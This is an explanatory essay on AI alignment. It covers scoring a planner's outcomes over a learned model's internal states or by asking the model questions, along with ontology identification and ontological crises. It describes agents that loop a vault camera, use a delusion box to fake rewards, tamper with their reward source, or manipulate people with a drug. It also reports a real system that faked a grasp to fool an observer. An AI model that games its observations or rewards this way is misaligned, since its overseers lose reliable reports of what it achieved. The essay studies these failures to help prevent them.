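# Giving a learned model a goal: utility functions over its internal states, and asking it questions instead

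## What a planner needs from a learned model

A model-based planner is a computer program that chooses actions by predicting their consequences. For each candidate plan, it runs a model of the world forward to predict what would happen, then scores the result. It carries out the plan with the best score. Programmers can write the model by hand for a game like chess, because the rules determine what each move does. They can't do this for most of the physical world, so they fit a model to recorded data. A learned model may predict very well even if nobody, including its designers, can say what its internal calculations represent.

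Somebody still has to define the score the planner uses. That person knows what they want in everyday terms, but the model calculates in terms that nobody chose. One option is to write a utility function over the model's internal states, which is a formula that computes a score from certain values inside the model. The other is to ask the model a question in a form people understand and score the answer.

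### The parts of the system

The post *agi will have learnt utility functions* lists the parts of a system that plans with a learned model. Sensors and controls connect it to the world. A filter updates an estimate of the world's state as new readings come in, and a world model simulates what a plan would lead to. A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that the planner can prefer plans with a higher expected number. The post treats the utility function as a separate module that will work with any planner as long as the inputs and outputs fit. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) similarly divides reinforcement learning, the method of training a program by rewarding what it does, into two steps: learning what to achieve from a user's feedback, and learning how to achieve it.

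The difficulty starts with the proviso about inputs. A planner can score either the sensor readings that a learned model predicts or the internal states from which the model predicts them.

The usual formal description of this situation is a partially observable Markov decision process. The world is in some state at each moment, and an action moves it to a new state with some probability. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and the action. The system never sees the state itself, only an observation that depends on it. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, write T(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′, and o = O(s) for the sensor reading that the observation function O produces from state s. They let part of the state describe O itself, so an action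 can change how a camera works as well as what is in front of it.

The last component is a score R, which can take either o or s as its argument. Everitt and Hutter give nearly identical algorithms for the two cases. Both infer the present state from past actions and observations, and simulate the future under every policy (a rule for choosing actions). The first then adds up R(o) over the simulated observations, while the second adds up R(s) over the simulated states.

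In a learned model, the internal states (also called latent states) serve as s. These are the values the model computes between its input and its output, and they come without labels. A model's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to represent the world, and a learned model's ontology need not contain anything a person would recognise as a diamond or a camera.

### A vault with a camera

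An example from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) shows the difference between R(o) and R(s). A building protects a diamond with a large array of sensors and actuators, too complicated for a person to operate. A learned model predicts what a camera will show next, given its video so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People can't follow most of the action sequences, but they can judge the predicted video. So the designers train another model to predict those judgments, and search for actions whose predicted video rates well. Some of the plans the search finds may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and their videos look just as good.

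A simplified version, with invented numbers, has two actions. "Guard" keeps the diamond in the vault with probability 0.7 and leaves the camera feed accurate. "Loop the video" replaces the feed with an old recording that always shows a diamond, and the real diamond stays in the vault with probability 0.2. We can score the outcome by the picture, giving 1 when it shows a diamond, or by the diamond itself, giving 1 when it is in the vault.

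| Action | Diamond | Probability | Picture shows | Score on the picture | Score on the diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | there | 0.7 | diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Guard | gone | 0.3 | empty pedestal | 0 | 0 |
| Loop | there | 0.2 | diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Loop | gone | 0.8 | diamond | 1 | 0 |

Guarding is worth 0.7 whether plans are scored on the picture or on the diamond. Looping is worth 1.0 on the picture and 0.2 on the diamond, so the planner loops in the first case and guards in the second. The model is the same in both cases, and all its predictions are correct. If plans are scored on the picture, a stronger planner would only find the loop more reliably. Christiano and Cotra's team thought adding cameras and more attentive judges was sensible, but didn't want to rely on either, because sufficiently sophisticated plans may defeat any given set of sensors and the owner would be installing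 equipment to protect the diamond from the vault's own control system.

### Self-delusion

The loop is a small case of a general problem that Ring and Orseau described in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They placed a "delusion box" between an agent and the world. The box is a function d from observations to observations, and the agent writes the program for d as part of each action. Initially, the box passes observations through unchanged.

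Their argument concerns a reward-seeking agent whose reward arrives as part of its observations and lies between 0 and 1. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box yields at least P · 1, because the agent can program it to give a constant reward of 1. Leaving it alone yields at most P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. If guarding the vault honestly earns an average of 0.7, that threshold is 1/1.3, or about 0.77, which is well short of certainty.

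Two of the other agents Ring and Orseau describe also use the box. One has a goal defined on observations, and it programs the box to produce the shortest string of observations that counts as success. Another earns utility by predicting its next input, and it uses the box to feed itself something predictable. Only the agent that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because a program it wrote itself can't teach it as much as the world can. Ring and Orseau present these claims as arguments rather than theorems, but the argument about the reward-seeking agent leaves little room for doubt.

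The effect doesn't require a very clever agent. Everitt and Hutter cite a real system that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand so that it looked to a human observer as if it were holding the object. They also point out that an agent has some reason not to fake the picture if its score is computed from the same camera it uses to see, because faking the picture would deprive it of information it may need. This deterrent is absent when the score uses a separate camera.

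One well-known repair changes when the scoring happens. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts an agent that predicts the output of its reward button with Daniel Dewey's observation-utility maximiser, which scores each plan's predicted outcome with its current scoring function. The first agent rates a plan to seize the button highly. Dewey's agent has no reason to, because it judges the plan by the scoring function it has before the plan corrupts it. This solves the problem of tampering with the score, but not the vault problem. The current scoring function still gives the loop 1.0 when applied to the predicted picture, so the function's input has to change as well.

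### Hibbard's reply

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed computing utility from an agent's model of its environment. He starts from an observation about himself. His dogs are out of sight, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen and considers them reasonably happy. He is evaluating his mental model of the dogs, which he inferred from his observations but which is distinct from those observations. Watching a film on television changes what he sees without changing what he believes about the dogs.

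For an artificial agent the proposal has two steps: learn a model of the environment from the history of actions and observations, and only then compute utility on the model's states. The agent spends a training period learning. It settles on the program q that best explains its history h, with shorter programs favoured in advance, and after that it switches to its mature utility function:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

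Here z is a possible history of the model's internal states. The formula scores each z and weights that score by the probability of z given the agent's actions and observations. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), computes these weights with Bayes' theorem. It multiplies the probability of z given the actions by the probability that z would produce the observations, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

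In the vault, the only thing about z that matters is whether the diamond is there. If the agent guards and then sees a diamond, the history is worth 1, because an untampered camera shows a diamond only if it is there. If the agent instead loops the video and sees a diamond, the history is worth 0.2, because the picture would have looked the same either way and the probability that the diamond is there stays at 0.2. The same picture gets two values because the history records what the agent did to the camera. This is why Hibbard insists that utility depend on actions as well as observations.

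He supports the proposal with two worked examples. In the simpler one, a hidden bit takes a random value on every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. The agent earns 1 whenever its guess from one step earlier matches the bit, and it has a switch that lets it write its own observations. With the switch off, it is always right on three of every four steps and right half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. Turning the switch on would make it lose track of the bit and lower its average to 0.5, so it leaves the switch off.

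The deluded agent does worse there because it can no longer observe its environment. In the vault, looping does worse because the diamond is more likely to vanish. If looping kept the diamond as safe as guarding did, both actions would score 0.7, and a score on the diamond would give the agent no reason to avoid the loop. This fits the formal result in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which splits the state into an inner state and a self-delusion. An agent whose utility depends only on the inner state has no incentive to delude itself, which is weaker than having an incentive not to. Hibbard regards his own functions as different in spirit from the ones in that paper. In his examples, the agent avoids delusion because it needs to keep observing, and he concedes that this need disappears in a deterministic world the agent has already learned. He also says that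 he has shown the behaviour only by example and has no proof for a broad class of agents.

The planner must also score future states by what the system believes about them now, not by what it will believe later. Suppose a third action loops the video and then erases every record of having done so. Afterwards the system would take the picture as genuine and assign a probability near 1 to the diamond being present, so a planner that scored those later beliefs would choose this action. Everitt and Hutter avoid this by using the system's current beliefs, which still put the probability at 0.2.

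None of this helps if the model is wrong, and a wrong model may cause more urgent problems. Hibbard's short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair.

### A formula or a question

According to Hibbard, how a designer can write u_q before the model exists depends on what the designer knows about the environment. If the environment is fully known, as in chess, the designer writes the utility function directly in terms of the model. If nothing is known, no such function is possible. The physical world is partly known, so the designer writes a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and the agent matches it to some structure in the model once it has learned one. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning. Hibbard assumes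 that algorithms for this matching exist but doesn't describe how they work.

To use a formula over internal states in the vault example, a person or program has to find the value inside the predictor that represents whether the diamond is there. That search can fail in several ways when nobody knows how the predictor represents things.

Christiano and colleagues propose instead to add a component to the predictor that answers questions about the predicted future, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and to use the answer to help rate the plan. They hope this will work because a predictor that correctly forecasts the feed from a tampered camera must somehow have taken the tampering into account. If the answers are true and come as probabilities, they are 0.7 for guarding and 0.2 for looping. A correct formula would give the same numbers, but someone would have to locate the diamond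 among the internal states to write it.

"Asking the model" can mean quite different things, however, and it is worth keeping them apart:

- **A fact about the outcome.** "Is the diamond still in the vault?" The answer is right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of it. Christiano and colleagues choose this kind of question on purpose, because it is about the outside world and leaves aside what the AI is "trying" to do.
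- **The verdict a person would give.** "How would the owner rate this plan?" The answer depends on what the owner gets to see. An owner who has only the picture is content with the loop every time; one who knows about the recording is not. Approval, the rating an overseer would give an action after considering it, is a question of this kind.
- **The model's own preference.** "Which of these outcomes do you prefer?" A predictor that has only ever learned to forecast video gives no reason to expect a preference about diamonds. Language models do answer when asked, and what those answers are worth is a separate matter.

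The distinction matters for value learning, the attempt to have a system learn what people want from examples or feedback. The system must determine what the learned values are a function *of*, and the data may not be enough to settle this. If the vault's owner rates only runs with accurate video, "the picture shows a diamond" and "the diamond is there" fit the ratings equally well. In the table above, the two scores differ only in the last row, where the video is looped and the diamond is gone.

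*Stable Pointers to Value II* illustrates this with a system that learns to build bridges from examples. If its goal is a classifier on observations, the system can satisfy it by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. The designers can add counterexamples with a television in front of the camera, but they can't foresee every trick, especially when the rest of the system keeps learning while the classifier stays fixed. A classifier that takes the model's state as input might reject even an unfamiliar trick because the plan builds no bridge.

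If the values depend on people's verdicts, a system can manipulate the people instead of the camera. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes its users care only about the drug. A system that has correctly learned to satisfy human preferences could then do very well by handing it out.

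## Writing a utility function on the model's internal states

A formula over a model's internal states is easy to write for someone who also wrote the model. In the vacuum world, a standard textbook example, a cleaner stands on one of two squares, A and B. The program keeps three variables: the cleaner's position, whether A is dirty and whether B is dirty. Together they give eight possible states. The cleaner can suck up dirt, move to the other square or wait, and its sensor reports only on the square beneath it.

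Lecture slides from Drake University suggest a score of one point per clean square per time step, perhaps with a point off for each move. Without the charge for moving, and with a discount factor γ that makes later steps count for less, the utility function is

U = Σ_t γ^t · (number of clean squares at step t)

Suppose both squares start dirty, the cleaner starts on A, γ is 0.9, and the planner looks three steps ahead, with no discount on the first step. Sucking, moving and sucking again leaves one clean square after the first step, one after the second and two after the third, which scores 1 + 0.9 + 2 · 0.81 = 3.52. Sucking once and then waiting scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, so the planner cleans both squares. If the planner instead scored the sensor, with a point for each reading of "clean", the first plan would score 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81 and the second would still score 2.71, so the cleaner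 would clean A and stay there.

The formula can count the dirt on B while the cleaner is on A because the programmer gave that dirt a variable and wrote rules that make the variable change as the dirt does. A learned model doesn't come with variables labeled this way. Training adjusts its internal calculation until the predicted sensor readings match the recorded ones, and many different calculations can produce matching predictions.

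### Relabelling the states

A short proof makes this precise. Take a model with a set of states S, a starting probability μ(s) for each state, and the transition probabilities T and observation function O from the previous section. Let f be any one-to-one map from S onto a set of new labels. Now build a second model from the first:

μ*(f(s)) = μ(s)

T*(f(s′) | f(s), a) = T(s′ | s, a)

O*(f(s)) = O(s)

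The first model's probability for a series of observations, given the actions, is a sum over all the state sequences that would produce those observations:

P(o₀, …, oₙ | a₀, …, aₙ₋₁) = Σ μ(s₀) · T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · … · T(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)

Because f is one-to-one, every state sequence in the first model has exactly one counterpart in the second, with the same probability and the same observations. The two sums therefore contain the same terms and are equal, so no recording, however long, can be evidence for one model over the other. A preference for shorter programs, like the one in Hibbard's proposal, may not distinguish them either, since swapping two labels in a table doesn't make the table longer.

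The utility function does have to change. A state labelled s* in the second model means what f⁻¹(s*) meant in the first, so the correct function is

U*(s*) = U(f⁻¹(s*))

or U composed with the inverse of f. This gives every plan the same expected utility as before. A designer who keeps the old formula computes the average of U(f(s)) instead of the average of U(s), and those can differ by any amount.

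In the vault, four states are enough to show the damage. Swap the labels of the two in which the video is looped:

| State | Meaning before the swap | Meaning after the swap | Old formula | Correct formula after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | diamond there, camera accurate | diamond there, camera accurate | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | diamond gone, camera accurate | diamond gone, camera accurate | 0 | 0 |
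| 3 | diamond there, video looped | diamond gone, video looped | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | diamond gone, video looped | diamond there, video looped | 0 | 1 |

Guarding still leads to state 1 with probability 0.7, so it scores 0.7. Looping now leads to state 3 with probability 0.8, and the old formula gives state 3 a score of 1. Looping therefore scores 0.8 and the planner picks it, although the diamond survives with a probability of only 0.2, which is the score the corrected formula gives looping.

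Testing might not reveal the mistake. The old formula and the correct one agree on states 1 and 2, so a designer who checks the formula against runs with an accurate camera will find it right every time. Four states can be numbered in 24 ways, and the old formula stays correct under only 4 of them. A neural network's state is a long list of numbers instead of a label, so f could vary far more. It could be a rotation of the whole list or any other reversible transformation.

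A designer could still learn something about f by watching what each state leads to. States 1 and 2 produce different pictures. If some later action restored the camera, states 3 and 4 would also lead to different pictures, and the designer could tell them apart. A formula that picks out states by what they lead to still works after the states are relabelled, because relabelling doesn't change what they lead to. In the vault as described so far, though, the recording plays forever, so the feed never distinguishes state 3 from state 4.

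### Merging the states

Merging two states doesn't change the model's predictions if they produce the same picture and, after every action, lead to the same later states with the same probabilities. States 3 and 4 meet this condition, so merging them into a single state, "looped", leaves a three-state model that predicts the camera feed exactly as well as before.

The planner now needs a score for "looped". The right score is 0.2, which used to be the probability of entering state 4 rather than state 3 (or the reverse, before the swap). The merged model doesn't contain that probability, so someone would have to supply it from another source. A designer who sets the score above 0.7, perhaps because the predicted picture looks fine, gets a planner that loops.

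Even a score of 0.2 works only while there is a single way to loop the video. Suppose a third action loops the video but keeps the guards on duty, and the diamond stays with probability 0.9. This action should rank above guarding, which should rank above the original loop. But both looping actions lead to the same merged state, so no score for that state can put one above 0.7 and the other below it. A formula that also depends on the action, like Hibbard's, would allow two different scores, but the designer would already have to know both probabilities, which amounts to having a second model of the vault.

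Merging is a worse problem than relabelling, because someone who finds f can recover the diamond from a relabelled model, while a merged model contains no information about it. Christiano and colleagues hope that a predictor which correctly forecasts a tampered feed must have taken the tampering into account. The three-state model does take it into account but still contains nothing about the diamond, so this isn't enough. Different training data could help. If some recordings show people opening the vault afterwards, a model has to keep the two states separate to predict what they find.

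### Diamonds in arbitrary programs

The vault has a list of states to inspect, but in the general case there may be no such list. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with AIXI, a theoretical agent with far more computing power than its environment. AIXI considers every program that takes its actions as input and outputs predicted sensor readings and rewards, treating each program as a hypothesis about how its actions produce them. A finite version, AIXI-tl, considers only programs shorter than l bits that run in less than time t.

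Suppose we want AIXI-tl to maximise the amount of diamond instead of its reward. The entry uses diamond because it has an unusually precise definition, so we can measure the amount by counting the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent has a webcam, and its best hypotheses are programs that predict the webcam's output very accurately. We know what the programs' outputs mean because they have to match the bits from the webcam, but we know nothing about the rest of each program. One might contain an atom-by-atom simulation of the room, but we wouldn't know its format or where in it to count.

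Arbital gives an extreme example of how unfamiliar a program could be. The program might predict the webcam's output by simulating a large universe, finding a superintelligent civilisation in it and giving that civilisation a reason to forecast the next bits. A formula for the amount of diamond would have to decode the civilisation's thoughts and find its concept of diamond, if it had one. No general rule extracts a count of carbon atoms from such a program. Since AIXI-tl averages over many programs, the formula would also have to work for every program with substantial weight.

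That leaves only functions of the sensory input, which means scoring the picture again, with the same weakness as in the vault.

One approach is to require every hypothesis to be a causal model, with named variables and arrows from causes to effects. A designer can then at least write "whatever causes the picture of a diamond", which would mean nothing for an arbitrary program. Another approach is to describe an object's structure. For example, a carbon atom is made of six of one kind of part, with six each of two other kinds nearby, and a search could look for anything in the model that fits. This formula again picks things out by their role. Both approaches depend on the model representing the world directly. But a causal model can also represent a computer running some other program, and the search then has to start again inside that program.

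### Not knowing the physics and not knowing the model

Arbital distinguishes two kinds of ignorance that could defeat the designer here. The first is an unknown substrate, which means we don't know what the world is ultimately made of and so don't know what a diamond really is. The second is an unknown representation, where we know what a diamond is but can't find its representation in the model.

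A variant that the entry calls AIXI-atomic suffers only from the first. Its hypotheses are all simulations of classical atoms in a format its programmers chose, where a carbon atom is always an object of type 6 with a list of its neighbours. Counting diamond then only requires finding each type-6 object bound to exactly four others. But the real world is not made of classical atoms. As evidence of quantum physics comes in, the agent's simplest remaining hypothesis is that a giant computer built of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the result to the webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world that contains this computer. Deciding what a utility function should do when its model changes this much is a separate problem.

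Only the second kind of problem arises with the vault. Its owner knows what a diamond is and would recognise one on the pedestal, and no discovery about quarks will change that. The second kind is also more pressing for a planner that learns its own model because, according to the entry, a system is likely to find more efficient ways of representing diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

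A commenter on the same page objects to the whole framing because diamonds are so easy to define that we are tempted to write the definition straight into the model. The commenter thinks everyone already agrees that this is a dead end for the values we care about, and considers it almost as obvious a dead end for diamonds. If a system can learn what a word refers to from its observations, the same process could update the meaning as the model changes. This is a fair objection to treating AIXI-tl as an argument against every method, but it doesn't refute the narrower conclusion that good predictions alone are not enough to work out how to write the formula.

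### What trained networks store

Arbitrary programs are a worst case, and real training might produce tidier models. Othello is a good test because the state of the world is just the position on the board. In this board game, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 grid, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small network of the same type as a language model, on 20 million games, according to *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026). The network learned to predict legal next moves from lists of moves such as "D3, E3", without being given the rules or told that there was a board.

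*Emergent World Representations* (2022), the original study, looked for the board with probes, which are small predictors trained to read one quantity from a network's internal states. Non-linear probes recovered the position accurately, but linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the internal values, did poorly when trained to classify each square as black, white or empty.

Those probes were trained on the wrong labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to say whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Accuracy rose from at most 75.0% to 99.6%, compared with 61.8% for always guessing the most common content of each square at each step. "Mine" and "yours" suit the task better than "black" and "white" because, as *Linear Latent World Models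 in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, the rule for a legal move depends only on which discs belong to the player moving and which to the opponent.

This is relabelling in a real network, and it would break a simple utility function. Suppose a designer wants black to hold many discs, finds an internal value that tracks the black discs on one turn, and sums it over the board. On the next turn the same value tracks the white discs, so the planner would alternate between favouring black and favouring white.

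A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses what the probe finds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a non-linear probe may have worked out the board on its own, since the list of moves determines the position. Linear probes are less able to do this, and Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the board by editing its internal states. They pushed the internal values in the direction for "mine" or "yours" to flip a disc, then compared the predicted moves with those legal on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it. So the network does use the board, though not always. From about the middle of the game, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completed the board.

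Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, found something closer to merging. They took networks trained on Othello moves and trained them further to output the board. The predicted boards were often wrong, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the real board. When the researchers fitted the networks to small sets of arbitrary labels, the networks also tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. A utility function that counts discs depends on the distinctions that were least useful for predicting the next move.

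Both findings can be true, because a probe trained on millions of games can extract the full board even though a network that has to adapt from a few examples relies on a coarser grouping. How much of the board a network represents seems to depend on its training. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary Othello network with a "myopic" one, in which training shapes the internal states at each move only to help the next prediction, not later ones. The myopic network represented much less of the board. It also trained less stably and predicted worse, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the cause.

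MuZero, DeepMind's program for board games and Atari, is closer still to the merged vault. It plans with a learned model that is trained to predict only the reward, the value of a position (the total reward to expect from it) and the policy (which moves to consider). The model's states don't have to describe the board. Two positions that agree on all three quantities, now and after every later sequence of moves, can share a state. This does no harm while the goal stays the same, but someone who wanted the model to play for a different goal, such as finishing a chess game with both bishops, might find that the states don't contain enough information about the bishops to score it.

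### Orbits without forces

One test comes from physics, where the valued quantity has a precise formula. Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from their previous ones. Its predictions on new systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² measures the share of variation that predictions account for, and its maximum is 1). They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet and had it predict the remaining forces.

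The force predictions were poor. The team looked for the rule behind the predictions using symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, which does not depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

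Some of this failure may be unavoidable. The force on a planet depends on the planet's own mass, but a light planet follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so its positions reveal little about that mass. A network that predicts orbits doesn't need it and can represent planets that differ only in mass the same way. This can't explain why distance disappears from the formula. The test is also indirect, because it measures how the network generalises after further training without examining its states.

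Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the original network's internal states. That network sorted each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and when they read the positions back from its internal values, a circular orbit appeared as a blurred cloud. They then trained new networks on simpler orbits, with coordinates as ordinary numbers and some noise added to the past positions, and varied how many past positions each network received.

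| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Linear probes could recover the force almost exactly from the network that was given two past positions. From the network given a hundred, they could instead recover the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse, as if that network fitted a curve to the whole orbit and continued it. A utility function written in terms of force for the first network would have to be written in terms of ellipses for the second. The network with the longer history predicted better over long stretches, so choosing the best long-range predictor means choosing the one in which force is harder to find.

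In these simpler simulations, the force depends only on the planet's position, which both networks received as input, so both had the information needed to compute it. They differed in whether they represented the force in a form that a weighted sum could recover. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that using a probe requires knowing in advance what to look for. They knew to look for ellipses from Kepler's work.

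### How much do representations have in common?

The most encouraging evidence suggests that training rarely produces the arbitrary relabellings the proof allows, in which f can be any reversible function. Networks trained on similar tasks may instead learn similar representations that differ by a simple transformation.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained one network on two versions of Othello with identical rules but scrambled names for the squares, so the same move had a different name in each. They fitted linear probes for the board separately in each version and compared their directions. Before any adjustment, the average similarity was 0.03, no better than chance, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. After the best rotation for each layer, it was 0.98, well above the 0.68 that rotation can produce even between random directions.

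The match extended beyond the probes. Chawla and colleagues fed in games from the ordinary version, applied a single rotation to the network's states at one layer, and checked the predictions against the scrambled version. The predictions were nearly perfect at every layer but the last. Without the rotation, they were far worse than random guessing. The network also shared much of its representation between versions with different rules. When the researchers used probe directions from one game to edit the board in another, the edits worked almost as well as with the second game's own probes.

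If f is usually a rotation, searching for it is much easier than decoding an arbitrary program. But these results come from a single network that learned both games, which favors reusing the same internal structure for both. For separate networks, Chawla and colleagues cite other work, including replications of the Othello result across architectures and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a conjecture that varied training pushes different models towards representations with the same geometry.

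Even a rotation is enough to break a formula, because at a similarity of 0.03, a utility function written for one version would read essentially unrelated values in the other. The researchers found the rotation between whole states by using pairs of states known to correspond. They could produce these pairs at will because they had scrambled the names themselves. The vault's owner has such pairs for runs with an accurate camera. To get them for the looped runs, someone would need to know where the diamond was, and if the model had merged those states, no rotation could recover the distinction between them.

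## Carrying the utility function over to another model

Suppose a designer has identified which internal states of the vault's model represent the diamond and has written a correct formula for it. The formula works only for that model. If further training changes the model, or an engineer replaces it with a better one, the designer has to identify the diamond again or translate the old formula into the new model's terms. Translation is also needed when a person states a goal in everyday terms and the planner uses a more detailed model than any person has.

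*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gave this situation its usual name, an ontological crisis. An agent that always keeps the ontology its programmers designed won't be very capable, so de Blanc wanted an agent that starts with a readable ontology and keeps its goal when it moves to a better ontology. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and is meant to keep a region at a certain temperature. It calculates temperature from the movement of atoms, but a quantum model may not include atoms at all.

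### De Blanc's map between two models

His method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each next state, with one column for each present state. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The agent's actions and sensors stay the same.

The translation is a map φ from new states to old ones. A new state may have no exact counterpart, so φ gives each new state s a probability distribution over the old states r. The translated utility is the average of the old utilities under that distribution:

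U₁(s) = Σ_r φ(r | s) · U₀(r)

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models differ only in their labels, φ should be the relabelling that matches them, and if they are nearly the same, φ should be nearly a relabelling. He adds a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which doesn't have to be a true inverse, and measures how well each model can simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, one can translate the present state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. With a good pair of maps, the translated result agrees with the new model's own prediction.

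He measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P · log(P/Q). It is zero when the approximation Q equals the true distribution P, and it grows when Q gives a low probability to things that P makes likely. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns. The method then searches for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

Σ_x D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ_x D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

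The two sums compare predictions about states, and the other two terms compare predictions about sensor readings. (The paper prints an extra map at the front of each sensor term, which makes the matrices the wrong size to multiply. The version here follows de Blanc's description in words.)

He tested this on an agent in a corridor. The old model has four squares, the agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then turns out that the corridor has five squares. A hill-climbing program, which starts from random maps and keeps any change that lowers the total, found several local optima. The best result from ten runs was this:

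| New square | Old square under φ | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. The fit is worse in the middle. A step right from new square 3 leads to square 4, but going through the old model gives square 4 a probability of only 0.36 and square 5 a probability of 0.50. De Blanc remarks that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true at the ends, but the middle square is recovered with a probability of only 0.276. If the goal had been to stand on old square 2, the middle square would now be worth 0.503, although nobody decided what a square between old squares 2 and 3 is worth.

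The ends of the corridor are easy to match because the agent can see them. The looped states in the vault are harder because the recording plays forever, so the picture is the same whether the diamond is there or gone. Suppose the old model predicted that looping the video keeps the diamond in place with probability 0.8, and better data have corrected this to 0.2 in the new model. If φ correctly maps "there" to "there", the two models disagree about what looping does. If φ maps the new "gone" to the old "there", both states have probability 0.8, so the models agree on everything and the quantity to be minimised is zero. Looping scores 0.8 under this translation, so the planner prefers it to guarding, which scores 0.7. A criterion based only on structure can't distinguish a corrected fact from a change of labels.

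De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and presents it as a starting point for discussion. It takes too much computation for large ontologies. He leaves open how to handle new sensors, time steps of different lengths, continuous models and models made of structured parts. He also doubts whether an agent should keep its uncertainty about which model is right separate from its uncertainty about the state of the world. As an alternative, he mentions a single large model in which programmers assign utilities to some states and the agent generalises to the rest.

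### From atoms to nuclei

The most discussed case is the diamond maximiser in Arbital's entry. AIXI-atomic, a version of AIXI that considers only universes made of classical atoms, ends up pursuing diamonds in an imaginary universe outside our own.

One might blame this on the narrow set of hypotheses, but allowing quantum universes wouldn't help if the utility function still counted only carbon atoms that are basic objects in the model. A quantum universe contains none of these, so it would get the same utility k whatever happened in it. Let p be the remaining probability that the universe is classical, and D the amount of diamond made of fundamental carbon. The expected utility of an action a is

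E[U | a] = (1 − p) · k + p · E[D | a, classical]

The term with k is the same for every action, so the choice depends entirely on the second term, even if p is one in a billion. Covering a planet in real diamond would score no better than doing nothing, unless it also changed how much diamond there would be in the improbable classical universe. This is why the entry treats giving quark universes no probability and giving them all the same utility as equivalent. The entry doesn't predict what the agent would do, because that depends on what such a classical universe would be like.

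The commonsense response is instead for the agent to conclude that a carbon atom was always a nucleus with six protons, that a bond is a pair of shared electrons, and that its old goal was about those. Arbital calls this utility rebinding. It would require a general rule that turns an old utility function and a new model into a new utility function, even after discoveries nobody foresaw when they wrote the rule. The Arbital entry contains no candidate for such a rule, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

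De Blanc's method provides such a rule for small models, but it replaces one flat list of states with another. A realistic planner would use a map with several levels. It would think about wings when designing an aeroplane, without working out every atom in them, about atoms when doing chemistry, and about nuclei when building a reactor. According to the entry, nobody had proposed a way to do probability theory with such maps. A utility function would have to apply at whichever level the planner was using, and continue to apply when a lower level was added.

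Better mathematics may not settle how to treat carbon-14. It has six protons and forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon-12, but it has eight neutrons instead of six. The old model had only one type of carbon atom, so the programmers never said whether neutrons mattered. "A nucleus with six protons" and "a nucleus with six protons and six neutrons" are both reasonable successors to the old definition, and the choice between them determines what counts as valuable. An agent that adopts the second would leave carbon-14 out of its diamonds.

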